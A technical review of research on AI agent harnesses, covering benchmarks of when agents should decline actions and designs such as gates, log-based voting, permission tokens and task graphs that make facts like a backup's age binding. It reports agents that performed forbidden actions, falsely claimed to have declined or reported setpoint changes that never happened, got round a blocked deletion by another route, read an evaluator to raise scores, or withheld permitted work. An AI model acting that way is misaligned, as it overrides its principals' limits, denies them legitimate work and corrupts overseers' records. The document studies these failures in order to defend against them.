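*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when not to act. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one version of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. In the other, a single change to the request, the environment or the tools makes it wrong to go ahead, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. A model passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random between the two can't score above 25%.

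The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. The models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. They were no more careful when the task would change something. They correctly declined 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only involved providing information.

In 97 pairs, the reason to stop appears only during the work, for example when a file's metadata gives one year and the official registry another. Liu and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where agents failed to decline these tasks, the agent had already received the decisive information in a tool result. This figure includes both agents that overlooked the information and agents that noticed it and continued.

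Some runs clearly belong to the second group. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing but still transferred $500 without it.

In 115 runs (2.6%), the agent took the forbidden action but said it had declined. Anyone who read only its final message would think the safeguard had worked. An evaluation of a safety rule therefore has to check the actions the harness carried out.

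Asking a model for its judgement is a more direct way to separate judgement from action. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave 18 models 1,076 tasks, some of which needed external tools, some none, and some a mixture. In one condition, the model only stated which tools the task required, and in the other it did the task and chose its tools freely.

On the mixed tasks, GPT-5 named the right tools but then used the wrong set in 73.6% of cases. It got both right in 7.9%. This shows that a model that answers a direct question correctly may still act inconsistently with that answer when it isn't asked. The study concerns whether a task needs a tool, so it does not show how models treat evidence against their beliefs.

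### When the agent acts but keeps the belief

Suppose an agent's plan falsely states that `orders` was backed up last night. When the agent tries to delete `orders`, the scheduler blocks the deletion and reports that the backup is too old. The agent responds by deleting the tables inside `orders` one at a time. The false statement is still in its plan and will shape whatever it tries next.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern behind many of the failed responses. Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a ledger of progress, and it often detected that the team was going in circles and made a new plan. The team then tried a different next step, but the mistaken belief behind the loop remained, and the agents ended up in a variation of the same loop. To address this failure, He and Yu propose removing a false belief, and everything that rests on it alone, before work resumes.

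Kraishan's results also suggest that noticing a fault is not enough to recover from it. After controlling for fault type, agents that noticed a fault were somewhat more likely to reach the same end state as in a fault-free run. When the analysis also controlled for the model, the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant. After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, nearly always with different arguments. Retrying can be sensible after a timeout, so these figures don't measure how many agents were acting on a belief they should have dropped.

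### Does more reasoning help?

Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they act. The studies reach different conclusions about whether this helps, partly because they measure different things.

Kraishan compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery did not differ reliably. The difference in noticing was clearest for the Qwen pair, and three pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

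Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are better at judging when they need tools and generally perform better overall. They ran three of their models both with and without reasoning. The table gives these models' scores out of 100, which measure how closely the tools a model named or used matched the tools required.

| Model | Judging tasks that need no tool | Acting on tasks that need no tool | Acting on tasks that need tools |
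|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 23.0 → 14.5 | 92.6 → 96.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0 → 24.6 | 45.5 → 18.9 | 57.3 → 97.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 → 40.0 | 21.9 → 22.4 | 94.5 → 95.9 |

With reasoning, the first two models became better at identifying tasks that needed no tool, but they used unnecessary tools more often. They also did better on tasks that needed tools. Reasoning seems to have made these models more likely to use tools whether or not the task required them.

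The two studies may conflict partly because Li and colleagues asked for a judgement, whereas Kraishan's agents had to raise the problem unprompted in the middle of a task. Kraishan also counted agents that noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it as not noticing. If reasoning models report less of what they notice, that would lower their score for noticing and might explain why they changed their actions more despite the lower score.

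Silent noticing can't explain every failure, though. Xu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum reasoning effort and read its reasoning, which showed no sign of doubt in 27 of the 30 failures. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues compared the same model with and without reasoning, so their results don't settle whether reasoning makes a model attend more closely to its evidence. For now, it seems unwise to choose a reasoning model on the assumption that it does.

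### Changing one fact

A transcript can show that a fact was in the context, but it is poor evidence of whether the fact affected the decision. An agent that declines to delete `orders` may have responded to the backup's age, or it may decline most deletions. To find out, we can repeat the earlier comparison of an old and a fresh backup with the model in the loop, changing only that fact:

1. Choose two values that the rule treats differently, such as 216 hours and two hours.
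2. Start both runs from the same saved state, with the same model, instructions, tools and history.
3. Make the backup tool return a different age in each run, and change nothing else.
4. Record the next action that the harness dispatches, whatever the agent writes about it.
5. Repeat both runs many times and compare how often the deletion goes ahead.

The size of the effect is

Pr(delete, given a fresh backup) − Pr(delete, given a stale backup)

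The effect is zero for an agent that always deletes and for one that never does. A large effect doesn't mean the rule holds. An agent that deletes 95% of databases with fresh backups and 5% of those with stale ones has an effect of 0.90, but it breaks the rule in one stale case out of twenty. The probability of deleting with a stale backup has to be examined separately, and it takes many runs to establish that it is low. Even if the agent never deletes in 300 runs with a stale backup, its true rate could be about 1%, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of never deleting in 300 runs.

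Repeating runs also guards against chance differences. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs of the same model on the same task, with no fault in either, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A tester who ran each version once could easily attribute a difference to a fact when sampling had caused it.

A tester can change the fact in the tool's output, which tests the whole path from observation to action, or write the age directly into the model's context just before the decision, which tests only the model. If only the second change affects the deletion, the harness is losing the fact before it reaches the model.

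Both versions still depend on what the model requests. To test whether the fact constrains the control flow, a programmer can replace the model with a few lines of code that always request the deletion, then check whether the harness still dispatches it when the backup is stale.

### Matched worlds in EpiSEM-Bench

EpiSEM-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, comes close to this test. Each of its 300 tasks is set in two worlds with the same request and tools, one where the operation is forbidden and one where it is allowed. In one pair, the user asks the agent to pay a supplier $42,800. The two worlds differ only in the largest payment the approver may authorise, which is $30,000 where the payment is forbidden and $50,000 where it is allowed.

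Some pairs change more than one fact. The database task described earlier changes both the result of the latest backup and the age of the last good one, so it can't show which fact an agent used.

The ten models gave the following results with all the evidence available. The last column subtracts the second rate from the first and roughly indicates how much the facts affected each model's behaviour. This measure is rough because the benchmark counts any forbidden operation as a violation, but counts a permitted task as complete only if the agent took no invalid action.

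| Model | Permitted task completed | Forbidden operation carried out | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3% | 4.0% | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.3% | 13.7% | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.0% | 12.0% | 54.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 5.3% | 51.7 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 51.0% | 3.0% | 48.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Flash | 68.0% | 28.0% | 40.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 89.7% | 62.7% | 27.0 |
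| Qwen3-14B | 92.0% | 77.3% | 14.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 85.3% | 75.7% | 9.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 57.7% | 59.3% | −1.6 |

MiMo-V2.5-Pro carried out forbidden operations about as often as it completed permitted ones. Qwen3-14B had the best completion rate, but mostly because it went ahead whether the operation was permitted or forbidden. GPT-6-Luna committed the fewest violations and left about half of the permitted tasks undone.

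Zhang and colleagues also hid some of the decisive facts from the ordinary tools. In the payment task, they hid the approver's limit, so the agent received the same information in both worlds. GPT-6-Luna declined to pay in both. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash paid in the permitted world and declined in the forbidden one. Both choices were correct, but the model had not received the limit in either run, so the difference must have come from chance.

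In another condition, the agent could ask a separate audit tool for the hidden facts. To succeed, it had to obtain them, withhold the operation in the forbidden world and complete it in the permitted one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best, at 58.4%. GLM-4.7-Flash never succeeded; it consulted the audit tool in only 1.7% of forbidden cases and usually performed the operation without it. Qwen3-14B completed 94.7% of the permitted tasks, but it obtained the missing facts and completed the task in only 15.4%. In most of the rest, it acted without the facts and was right only because the operation happened to be allowed.

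Other agents obtained the facts and still didn't use them properly. MiMo-V2.5-Pro consulted the audit tool in 43.2% of the forbidden cases, but obtained the facts, withheld the operation and ended the task correctly in only 16.2%. GPT-6-Luna mostly failed by withholding operations that were permitted. In one such task, it learned that an invoice was unpaid and that an earlier payment had been reversed, which was enough to allow the payment. It then asked for confirmation that the invoice belonged to the supplier and stopped.

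## How can a harness make a fact binding on the scheduler?

Models sometimes carry out forbidden operations even when they have all the evidence, so a binding fact has to limit what the scheduler can dispatch, whatever the model requests. A programmer can repair the database code this way in four stages, each of which leaves less to the model.

### Repairing the deletion code

The simplest repair puts the backup's age in the prompt:

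```
for db in inventory:
    status = call_tool("backup_status", db)
    action = ask_model(rules, db, status.age_hours)
    dispatch(action)
```

The model now has both the rule and the number 216 when it chooses the action, but the harness will still dispatch whatever the model requests.

Next, the programmer stores the age in a typed field, a named place that accepts only one kind of value:

```
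    facts[db] = BackupFact(age_hours=status.age_hours)   # must be a number
```

Code copies the age from the tool's output into `facts`, which the harness keeps outside the context, so the age survives compaction. But no code checks that field yet, so the loop will still delete `orders` if the model outputs a delete call.

The age starts to constrain the run once the delete step requires it:

```
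def delete_database(db):
    fact = facts.get(db)
    if fact is None or fact.age_hours > 24:
        return refuse(db, "no fresh backup on record")
    storage.drop(db)
```

A missing age now has the same effect as a stale one. If the recorded age is right, the function satisfies Moses's principle that a component must know the precondition of its action. But an agent with a shell can still bypass the function by running the storage system's own delete command or emptying the tables one at a time. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a runtime that controls what agents may do, argues that a confirmation check is insufficient if it sits in a wrapper rather than at the operation that touches the resource.

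The last repair closes the other routes by changing who can delete:

```
# The agent's account can read the databases but not change them.
# delete_database runs in a separate process, the only one with GATE_KEY.
    storage.drop(db, key=GATE_KEY)
```

The agent must not be able to write to `facts` either, since it could then open the gate by recording an age of two hours.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole harness. When an agent starts, L3M creates a token for each thing the agent may do, such as write to one directory. Every operation on files, processes or the network takes a token as an argument, so a tool without the right token cannot express the call. Text that the model reads can affect its requests but cannot change its permissions.

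| Version of the code | What holds however the model behaves | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Age in the prompt | The model receives the age before it chooses | Whether the deletion goes ahead |
| Age in a typed field | The scheduler's code can read and compare the age | Whether the deletion goes ahead |
| Delete function requires the field | This function deletes nothing without a fresh backup on record | Whether the agent destroys the data by another route |
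| Only the gate can delete | The agent deletes nothing without a fresh backup on record | Which databases it proposes, and what it does after a refusal |

The guarantee in the last row holds only if the gate's code is correct, its key stays secret, and the recorded age is true and current.

### Voting on a shared log

The repaired code has one rule and one dangerous action. A real harness may have dozens of both, and needs a general way to get every action past every relevant check. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, propose an agent whose parts communicate only through a shared log. Each action passes through four components:

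1. The driver calls the model and appends the action it proposes to the log, as an "intention".
2. One or more voters read the intention and append their votes.
3. The decider reads the votes, applies the current voting policy and appends a commit or an abort.
4. The executor reads the commit, carries out the action and appends the result, which the driver passes to the model.

Suppose the driver appends an intention to delete `orders`. A voter written in ordinary code finds the age of 216 hours in the log and votes against the deletion, and the decider appends an abort. The executor then does nothing, and the driver calls the model again. The executor can act only if a log entry permits it, whereas in the original harness the log was a record for people to read later.

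Every entry has a type, and each component may append only certain types. The executor runs code the model wrote, so it may append results but not votes or commits. Voters and the decider run on separate infrastructure that the executor cannot reach. Otherwise, a single wrongly approved action could replace the voters with programs that approve everything.

Balakrishnan and colleagues distinguish the rules the owner wants from the rules the voters enforce, and LogAct guarantees only the latter. If a programmer means to set a 24-hour limit but types 42, LogAct will enforce a 42-hour limit.

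A voter also can't safely approve an action based on what it has just observed in the outside world, because something else may change the world before the action runs. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a stored number that must not fall below zero. A voter reads 1 and approves a subtraction, but another program subtracts first, and the result is −1. The voter can instead check that the action itself locks the number and subtracts only if the result wouldn't be negative. Similarly, the deletion request could include the 24-hour condition, and the storage server could test it while blocking changes to the backup records.

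LogAct was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in an agent's environment is meant to make the agent do something its user never requested.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, no voters | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| Older model, rule-based voter | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| Older model, rule-based voter and LLM voter | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |
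| Newer model, no voters | 0% | 91.8% | 13.3 s |

The two-voter setup used 13% more tokens than the older model alone. The attacks that still succeeded needed only a reply, so the voters had no intended action to vote on.

The drop from 48.2% to 1.4% probably overstates the protection against new attacks, because Balakrishnan and colleagues produced the rules by having an LLM study the older model's runs on the same benchmark.

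In the setup with two voters, the decider committed an action if either voter approved it, so the LLM voter could overrule the code voter's rules. This policy recovered most of the useful work that the rules had blocked, but it would be wrong for the backup rule, which would then be only as reliable as the LLM voter. LogAct also supports a policy that requires both votes, which lets the code voter block a deletion by itself.

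The log took up little space. A 30-second programming task produced about 80 kilobytes, 70 of which were the agent's standing instructions. The log also helped with recovery. In one test, Balakrishnan and colleagues stopped a slow agent after it had processed 1,184 of 2,000 folders. A second agent read the log, spent 31 seconds working out what remained and why the code was slow, and finished the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. During this recovery the decider committed every intention without waiting for votes, so the test is evidence for the value of the log but not of the voting.

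### Computing the next step from the log

L3M also makes the log the source of the agent's state, but a single process called the sequencer writes it and determines what happens next. Messages, model replies and tool results wait in a queue. The sequencer appends those consistent with the log, and then computes the next step with what programmers call a fold. It starts from an initial state *s*₀ and applies each log entry *e* in order:

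*sₙ* = *f*(*sₙ*₋₁, *eₙ*)

The state *sₙ* determines what the harness must do next, such as call the model or end the turn. The sequencer stores this decision in the log before carrying it out.

The scheduler in this design reads the log but may still ignore a fact in it. For the backup's age to affect the next step, the fold *f* has to keep the number, and the code that picks the step has to compare it with 24. If *f* discards the number, the original fault recurs.

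L3M restricts actions through tokens instead of putting every action to a vote. The agent can act without review if the harness can undo the action or a token has limited the action's reach in advance. Other actions go to a reviewing model that has no tools. If the agent and the reviewer can't find a safer way to do the work, a person decides. Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. They proved that, under the default settings, an action can't skip review if the harness can't undo it and no token confines it. The proof doesn't cover whether the reviewer decides well.

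Storing each step first also lets a restarted process continue from the log after a crash, but it doesn't ensure that outside actions happen exactly once. If the process crashes after the storage server deletes `orders` but before the log records the result, the next process has to check whether the deletion happened.

*Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) explains that folding such a log twice gives the same state, but the same events can enter the log in a different order. In one of its examples, two pieces of code respond to the same event, and one sets a value to 1 while the other sets it to 2. The final value depends on which runs last. A designer who wants a warning to prevail over an approval, whichever arrives first, therefore has to write that rule into the fold.

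He also checked every place where 5,540 public logs could be cut, as a programmer might cut a log to restart an agent from an earlier point. Of 317,296 possible cuts, 36,251 separated a model request from its result, so the part before the cut was not enough to justify continuing. Cutting a log also cannot undo a deletion recorded in the discarded part.

### A task graph with fixed recovery rules

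A harness can also fix the order of the work before it starts. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes a design called Graph Harness, in which a planner, possibly an LLM, first draws up a graph of steps. An arrow from one step to another means that the second needs the first. The scheduler then computes which steps are ready:

*U* = {*v* : *v* is waiting to run, and every step with an arrow to *v* has succeeded}

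For `orders`, the graph would contain an arrow from "check backup" to "delete database". The model could not run the deletion first or request both at once, because the deletion would not be in *U* until the check had succeeded.

A step counts as "succeeded" when its output passes a test called its contract. If the contract for the backup check requires only a number, a backup age of 216 hours passes and the deletion becomes ready. To block the deletion, the contract has to require an age of at most 24 hours.

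When a step fails, the harness first retries it, then may change its settings, and only then may ask for a new plan. A counter for each step records how far it has gone through this sequence, and the code rejects any attempt to skip ahead. Each step also has a time limit and a maximum number of retries, so a plan can't run forever. The graph never changes during a run. Changing its structure creates a new numbered version, so an auditor can tell which plan was in force when an action ran.

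This sequence suits a network error better than a stale backup. If the 24-hour limit is one of the step's settings, a repair could raise it to 240 hours. A new plan could also leave out the backup check. Wei expects a missing arrow to be noticed when a later step produces bad output from incomplete input, but a deletion that should never have run produces output that looks the same as a proper one's. A separate rule should therefore reject any plan in which a production deletion lacks a backup check, and the limit should be stored where the repair code can't change it.

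Contracts can also pass bad output. If an output that passes the contract check for step *v* is correct with probability *pᵥ*, and errors are independent, then the probability that all outputs are correct is at least the product of the *pᵥ*. With ten steps at 99% each, that lower bound is only about 90%. Code that compares two numbers is hardly ever wrong, but a model that judges whether a report is adequate may often be wrong.

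Wei has not implemented the design. He cites an earlier system, Routine, in which structured plans raised the accuracy of multi-step tool calls from 41% to 96% in company settings. That result supports planning ahead, but it doesn't test Graph Harness's fixed plans or recovery rules.

### Requiring a justification for each dispatch

A task graph controls the order of steps, whereas Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, control the single moment of dispatch. In their model, an operation can start only if all of the following hold:

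- Eight checks pass. They cover the identity of the agent, its declared right to use the tool, the caller, the types of the arguments, the link to the actual tool, the permissions from the host, the resources involved and the required integrity.
- A person has approved this particular operation, if it needs approval.
- The run is still active.
- The agent has not used up its quota of tool calls.

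If the harness can't evaluate one of the checks, the operation does not start. When an operation starts, the harness creates a record called a witness, containing the request, the result of every check, the approval and the call count as they were just before dispatch. Lo and colleagues prove that every dispatch in their model has a valid witness, whatever the language model outputs.

The backup rule would need its own check, or a place within the check on resources. A useful record for deleting a database with a fresh backup might look like this:

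```
operation:  delete_database("orders"), request 57
fact:       backup_age_hours = 2, from backup_status call 118
rule:       backup_age_hours <= 24, passed
approval:   storage team, for request 57 only
```

The request number matters because approval for one deletion should not release another. Lo and colleagues prove that the model has this property, but Touba, the programming language they built, does not yet implement it. A Touba program pauses until a person approves, but it does not tie the approval to one prepared operation. In a loop that writes two invoices, it does pause separately for each.

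The proof also assumes that the checks are correct, no action can bypass them and nothing crashes. To test the model, Lo and colleagues explored 4,608 combinations of checks, approvals and quotas. They then removed one condition at a time, and their test program detected the fault in all ten weakened versions.

They also compared Touba with three existing agent frameworks on seven business cases, using seven models. With Touba's native interface, six models completed all 35 runs and the other completed 30. No method did better with any of the models. The checks did not appear to reduce the amount of work completed, but seven cases are too few to rule out a small reduction.

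Agent libOS similarly requires several independent conditions, including permission for the resource, permission within the current task and enough budget. Human approval can't replace a missing permission. The runtime repeats checks that depend on changeable state at dispatch instead of relying on an earlier preview. Past records never grant permission, so a log entry showing that someone allowed yesterday's deletion can't authorise today's. In Zhang's tests of the full runtime, the rates of unauthorised effects and wrongful denials were both 0 out of 119. He reports one known exception to the rule that every dispatch must pass the checks, and says the results describe the tested setup and are not general rates.

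### Checking the state that would result

Actions that each pass their own check can still be bad in combination. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents sharing a $100,000 budget. One proposes a $45,000 purchase and the other a $60,000 purchase. Each fits the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000.

The same thing can happen with databases. Suppose a company keeps two copies of its customer records and must never lose both. Two agents can each correctly observe that both copies exist, then delete different ones, leaving the company with neither.

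Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, sends every proposed change to one component that has access to the whole state. The component works out what the state would be after the change and tests it against a list of invariants, statements that must always be true. If the first purchase goes through, $55,000 remains in the budget, and the component denies the request for $60,000. It records each denial with the invariant the change would have broken. The component runs ordinary code, although the agents that propose changes may use LLMs.

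The invariants do not determine which purchase is more valuable, so the result depends on which request comes first. Sterling also notes that the system will enforce a badly written invariant as strictly as a good one. The proof covers the recorded state, so if another program deletes a database without going through the component, the record will be wrong.

### When a rule crashes

A system fails open if it allows an action when the check itself fails, and fails closed if it blocks the action.

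Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, describe a system with rules that fail open. In EvoTrias, a coding agent repeatedly tries to improve a program, and a separate evaluator scores each version. Hooks, small programs that run before each tool call, stop the agent from reading the evaluator's code. If a rule in a hook crashes, the hook layer logs the error, skips the rule and runs the others. Ai and colleagues chose this so that one faulty rule can't disable the whole layer. In outline, the code works like this:

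```
for rule in rules:
    try:
        if rule(action) == DENY:
            return DENY
    except Exception as error:
        log.write(error)              # skip this rule
return host_permissions(action)       # the host's usual settings apply
```

The other rules can still deny the call. If none does, the tool's normal permissions apply, and these may allow it. A similar risk arises when the hook can't get a lock in time, because it then runs no rules and the outcome depends on what the host does when it gets no answer.

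The choice is reasonable for EvoTrias because the agent's instructions also forbid reading the evaluator, which runs as an isolated service where possible. The harm from a failure is also limited. When Ai and colleagues deliberately let several systems read the evaluator, scores rose by 0.093 on average, but by only 0.009 on new problems. A researcher who discovers a misleading score can discard it and rerun the experiment.

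The same code would be dangerous for the backup rule. If the backup tool times out and leaves the age empty, Python raises an error when the hook compares the empty value with 24. The hook then skips the rule, and the deletion can go ahead even though the backup's age is unknown.

Returning `DENY` after the error would fix this, but a crash in a rule about databases could then block the agent from reading a text file. Each EvoTrias rule already has a filter that specifies which calls the rule covers. A programmer could use these filters to deny only the calls that a broken rule covers. If the filter itself crashes, the harness could still allow reads and block deletions.

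LogAct fails closed when its policy requires a vote. If a voter crashes, the decider never commits and the agent stops until someone restores the voter. This is safe for the database but can leave other work half done. Operators also need a way to handle urgent exceptions, or they will be tempted to switch off the gate whenever the backup tool is down. Approval for one named operation is safer than a switch that disables the rule for everyone.

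### What a gate can enforce

Even a gate that never crashes can enforce only certain kinds of rule. Lo and colleagues trace their design to work by Fred Schneider, who characterised the safety policies that a program can enforce by monitoring a run.

A monitor that can stop a run before any step has to decide from the steps so far. If it stops one run after certain steps, it must stop every run that begins with those steps. It can therefore enforce a policy only if every forbidden run has a first bad step, after which nothing could make the run acceptable again. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties.

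The backup rule is a safety property, because a run first breaks it at an identifiable step, the deletion of a database with a stale backup. "The agent eventually deletes every retired database" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happen. However long the agent has waited, it might still delete the database tomorrow, so the monitor can never establish that the run has failed. Adding a deadline of Friday creates a definite moment of failure, but the gate can't enforce the deadline, because it can't keep Friday from passing and stopping the agent won't delete the database.

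A gate can therefore stop a bad step but can't ensure a good outcome. After a refusal, the agent may make a new backup and try again, which is what the company wants. It may also give up, or repeat the request until its budget runs out. A gate that refused every deletion would satisfy the backup rule but also block legitimate deletions. Similarly, LogAct's rule-based voter stopped nearly all the attacks but also much of the useful work.

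Gates also check only the actions that pass through them, so an agent can tell its user that it has deleted `orders` even though the gate blocked the request. Some AgentDojo attacks similarly succeeded through a reply alone. If false reports matter, the harness should generate the outcome report from the executor's result.

A monitor that checks one run at a time also can't verify that a scheduler knows a fact, because knowledge depends on other possible runs too. A reviewer still has to ask whether the field could contain 2 when the backup is old.

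### Should code or the model be in control?

Gates can't produce good outcomes, so some part of the system has to choose useful actions. The case for letting the model choose is strongest when nobody can describe the work in advance. For example, a planner can't list the files a repair will affect before it has read the bug report. LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, lets a program change its graph during a run and choose paths based on a model's output. Wei accepts that for exploratory tasks, this is better than his fixed plans.

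Models can also respond to rules that nobody wrote into the code. Suppose the agent finds a message from the legal department asking staff to keep `orders` because of a court case. The backup is two hours old and the gate has no field for court cases, so the gate would allow the deletion. A model that reads the message may recognise the problem and stop.

Better models may need fewer checks, too. On AgentDojo, the newer model without voters completed more tasks than the older model with them, and no attack succeeded. But the newer model came out after the benchmark, and Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that its training may have included the attacks. They also argue that even a perfect model would need protection from crashes and delays. For example, a model could correctly decide to delete `orders` at 10:00, and the backup system could develop a fault at 10:01.

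The argument for code is strongest for work with exact answers. *Symbolic scheduling over bounded LLM calls is the right model*, a short design note, proposes that code store the state, track finished work and build each prompt, while the model makes judgements such as whether a document is relevant. If the code can't determine the next step, it calls the model for a list of smaller goals, which it stores and works through. This lets the model plan for unforeseen situations without having to remember which goals remain. The note acknowledges that choosing the next task is the hard part, and it offers no measurements.

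Ai and colleagues found that giving the coding agent freedom to write programs helped, and EvoTrias improved part of a 680,000-line optimisation library by up to 16.9%. Letting the agent also steer the overall search lowered scores and raised costs. EvoTrias used about 64% fewer tokens than a system in which four agents steered their own search. On one benchmark, that system left fewer solutions with scores near zero, and Ai and colleagues think its agents' fuller access to past attempts probably helped them repair those attempts. These results come from searching for better programs, where an evaluator can score every attempt, so they may not carry over to work without a clear score.

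Agents can also help write the code that controls them. In L3M, an agent that keeps repeating the same steps can turn them into a program and use it as a new tool. The harness accepts the program only if it stays within the agent's existing permissions, so the tool can speed up the agent's work without giving it new power to delete things.

For the database, it seems best to divide control between the model and code according to what each can do reliably. The model can propose which databases to delete, and it can stop a deletion for a reason that no rule covers, so the list of rules doesn't have to be complete. Code checks the backup's age, and the model can't override a refusal. A cautious model can block useful work, so someone has to review its objections. If the company urgently needs to delete a database whose backup is 25 hours old, the agent can ask a person to approve that one deletion,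 but it can't grant the exception itself.

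## How can the system tell that a recorded fact is true and current?

A gate that compares the backup's age with 24 uses whatever number the harness has stored. If `facts["orders"]` holds 2 while the last good backup is nine days old, the gate always allows the deletion. Making the record binding also makes its errors more dangerous, because no later step is likely to check the number.

A recorded fact can become false even when every tool works as designed. In an example from *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an agent assigns a company asset to an employee. The tool confirms the assignment but doesn't mention that a company workflow also changed the asset's priority. Under the new priority, a later transfer of the asset breaks company policy, but a gate that still holds the old priority will approve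 it.

Gao and colleagues' harness, E-Ledger, records hidden rules alongside the current state, and adds a rule only after an agent has tested it in a fresh copy of the environment. With the full harness, 95% of runs on 20 test tasks broke no policy. When they removed the tested rules but kept the gate, this fell to 85%, and the share of tasks completed safely fell from 75% to 40%. The drop from 95% to 85% is only two runs, but it illustrates that correct gate code can't make up for missing facts.

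### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the agent makes a new backup of `orders` before deleting it. The harness could record "fresh backup" on any of these grounds:

| Evidence | Example | Errors it can still contain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | The model writes that it made a backup an hour ago | The agent may never have run the command, or may have misread the result |
| A tool's report on its own action | The backup command returns "success" | The tool may have accepted the request without producing a usable backup |
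| A fresh reading of the environment | The harness asks the storage server for the newest backup | The server may return an old cached answer or describe the wrong database, and the state can change afterwards |
| An independent reading | A separate program restores the backup on a test server | The program may rely on the same faulty source, and its result also goes out of date |

Test-restoring a backup can take hours, whereas reading a status field takes a second, so few harnesses could run a test restore before every action, but it seems reasonable before a deletion that nobody can undo. Some checks are also risky themselves. *Before Agents Act* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a check that freezes production storage to test whether a rollback would work. The freeze needs its own approval, which needs its own evidence, and without a limit on this recursion the harness could keep requesting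 checks forever.

### Setpoint changes that never happened

An experiment on real equipment shows how far an agent's account can differ from what it did. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let LLM agents adjust an air-handling plant at their institute in South Korea. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber. An agent had to bring either the chamber's temperature or the dew point of the air leaving it into a target band by changing a setpoint, the value a controller is meant to maintain.

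Every command went through a safety layer written in ordinary code. The layer checked whether the run allowed changes to the setpoint, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently changed anything, and whether the change respected limits on its size and timing. If the command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it back from the controller and logged the command. It also logged refused commands. The agent was given a goal but had to learn from refusals which setpoint it could change.

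Over 14 runs, the layer received 61 commands and rejected 25. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. No setpoint changed except through the layer, and the agents reached the target band in 12 runs.

In one of the other two runs, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time, it reported five setpoint changes and gave read-back values for four of them. Twice it observed that the setpoint had not moved, and it blamed the plant.

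The safety layer could not prevent the false reports, since gates don't check what an agent reports, but its log exposed them. Joo and Kim conclude that the layer's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what happened. A harness could also check each reported change against the log during the run. This would have caught the first false report within minutes instead of leaving the chamber unattended for three hours.

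In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported changes that had not happened. With GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in the evidence from the same turn. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data in every turn, the range was 4% to 19%. In two GLM-5.2 runs, the experiment's software put current readings into every prompt and asked again for a tool call whenever the agent answered without one. In those runs, 31% to 38% of claims were unsupported, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs, but the two runs were also shorter. Language models scored the claims, and two of them agreed closely on the totals for each run but less well on individual turns.

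Even the layer's own read-back shows only that the controller holds the new number. The chamber takes hours to respond, so its temperature needs a separate reading. A harness can also record a reading that is current but false, because one dew-point sensor inside the chamber reads high and the plant's relative-humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%, where the plant mostly operates.

### Loops that mistake stagnation for progress

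Some agents run for days towards an open-ended goal, such as attracting more users to a website. After each change, the system has to decide whether to keep it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compares three ways of making this decision while keeping the agent and its tools the same. The study measured the real effect of every change with simulated users, who were isolated from the agent so that it could not influence their responses.

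The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measurement showed no change or a decline. Because the agent makes this claim every time, the claim doesn't indicate whether the change helped, just as the `True` in the original backup code didn't indicate the backup's age.

When the agent judged its own work, the loop therefore accepted everything, and later changes wiped out 19% of the best result it had reached. A separate language model judged the changes better, but still not well, even though it could read the complete work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. The loop that used the outside measurement achieved better results than the one that relied on the agent's judgment.

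Park and Choi also ran a task where the work contained all the evidence of success, and the same judge accepted no false progress. This suggests that the judge struggled in the open-ended task mainly because it lacked information. In another variant, the agent learned only whether the outside check had accepted its change, not the measured numbers. The average result was 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent received the numbers, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the decision to keep or reject each change.

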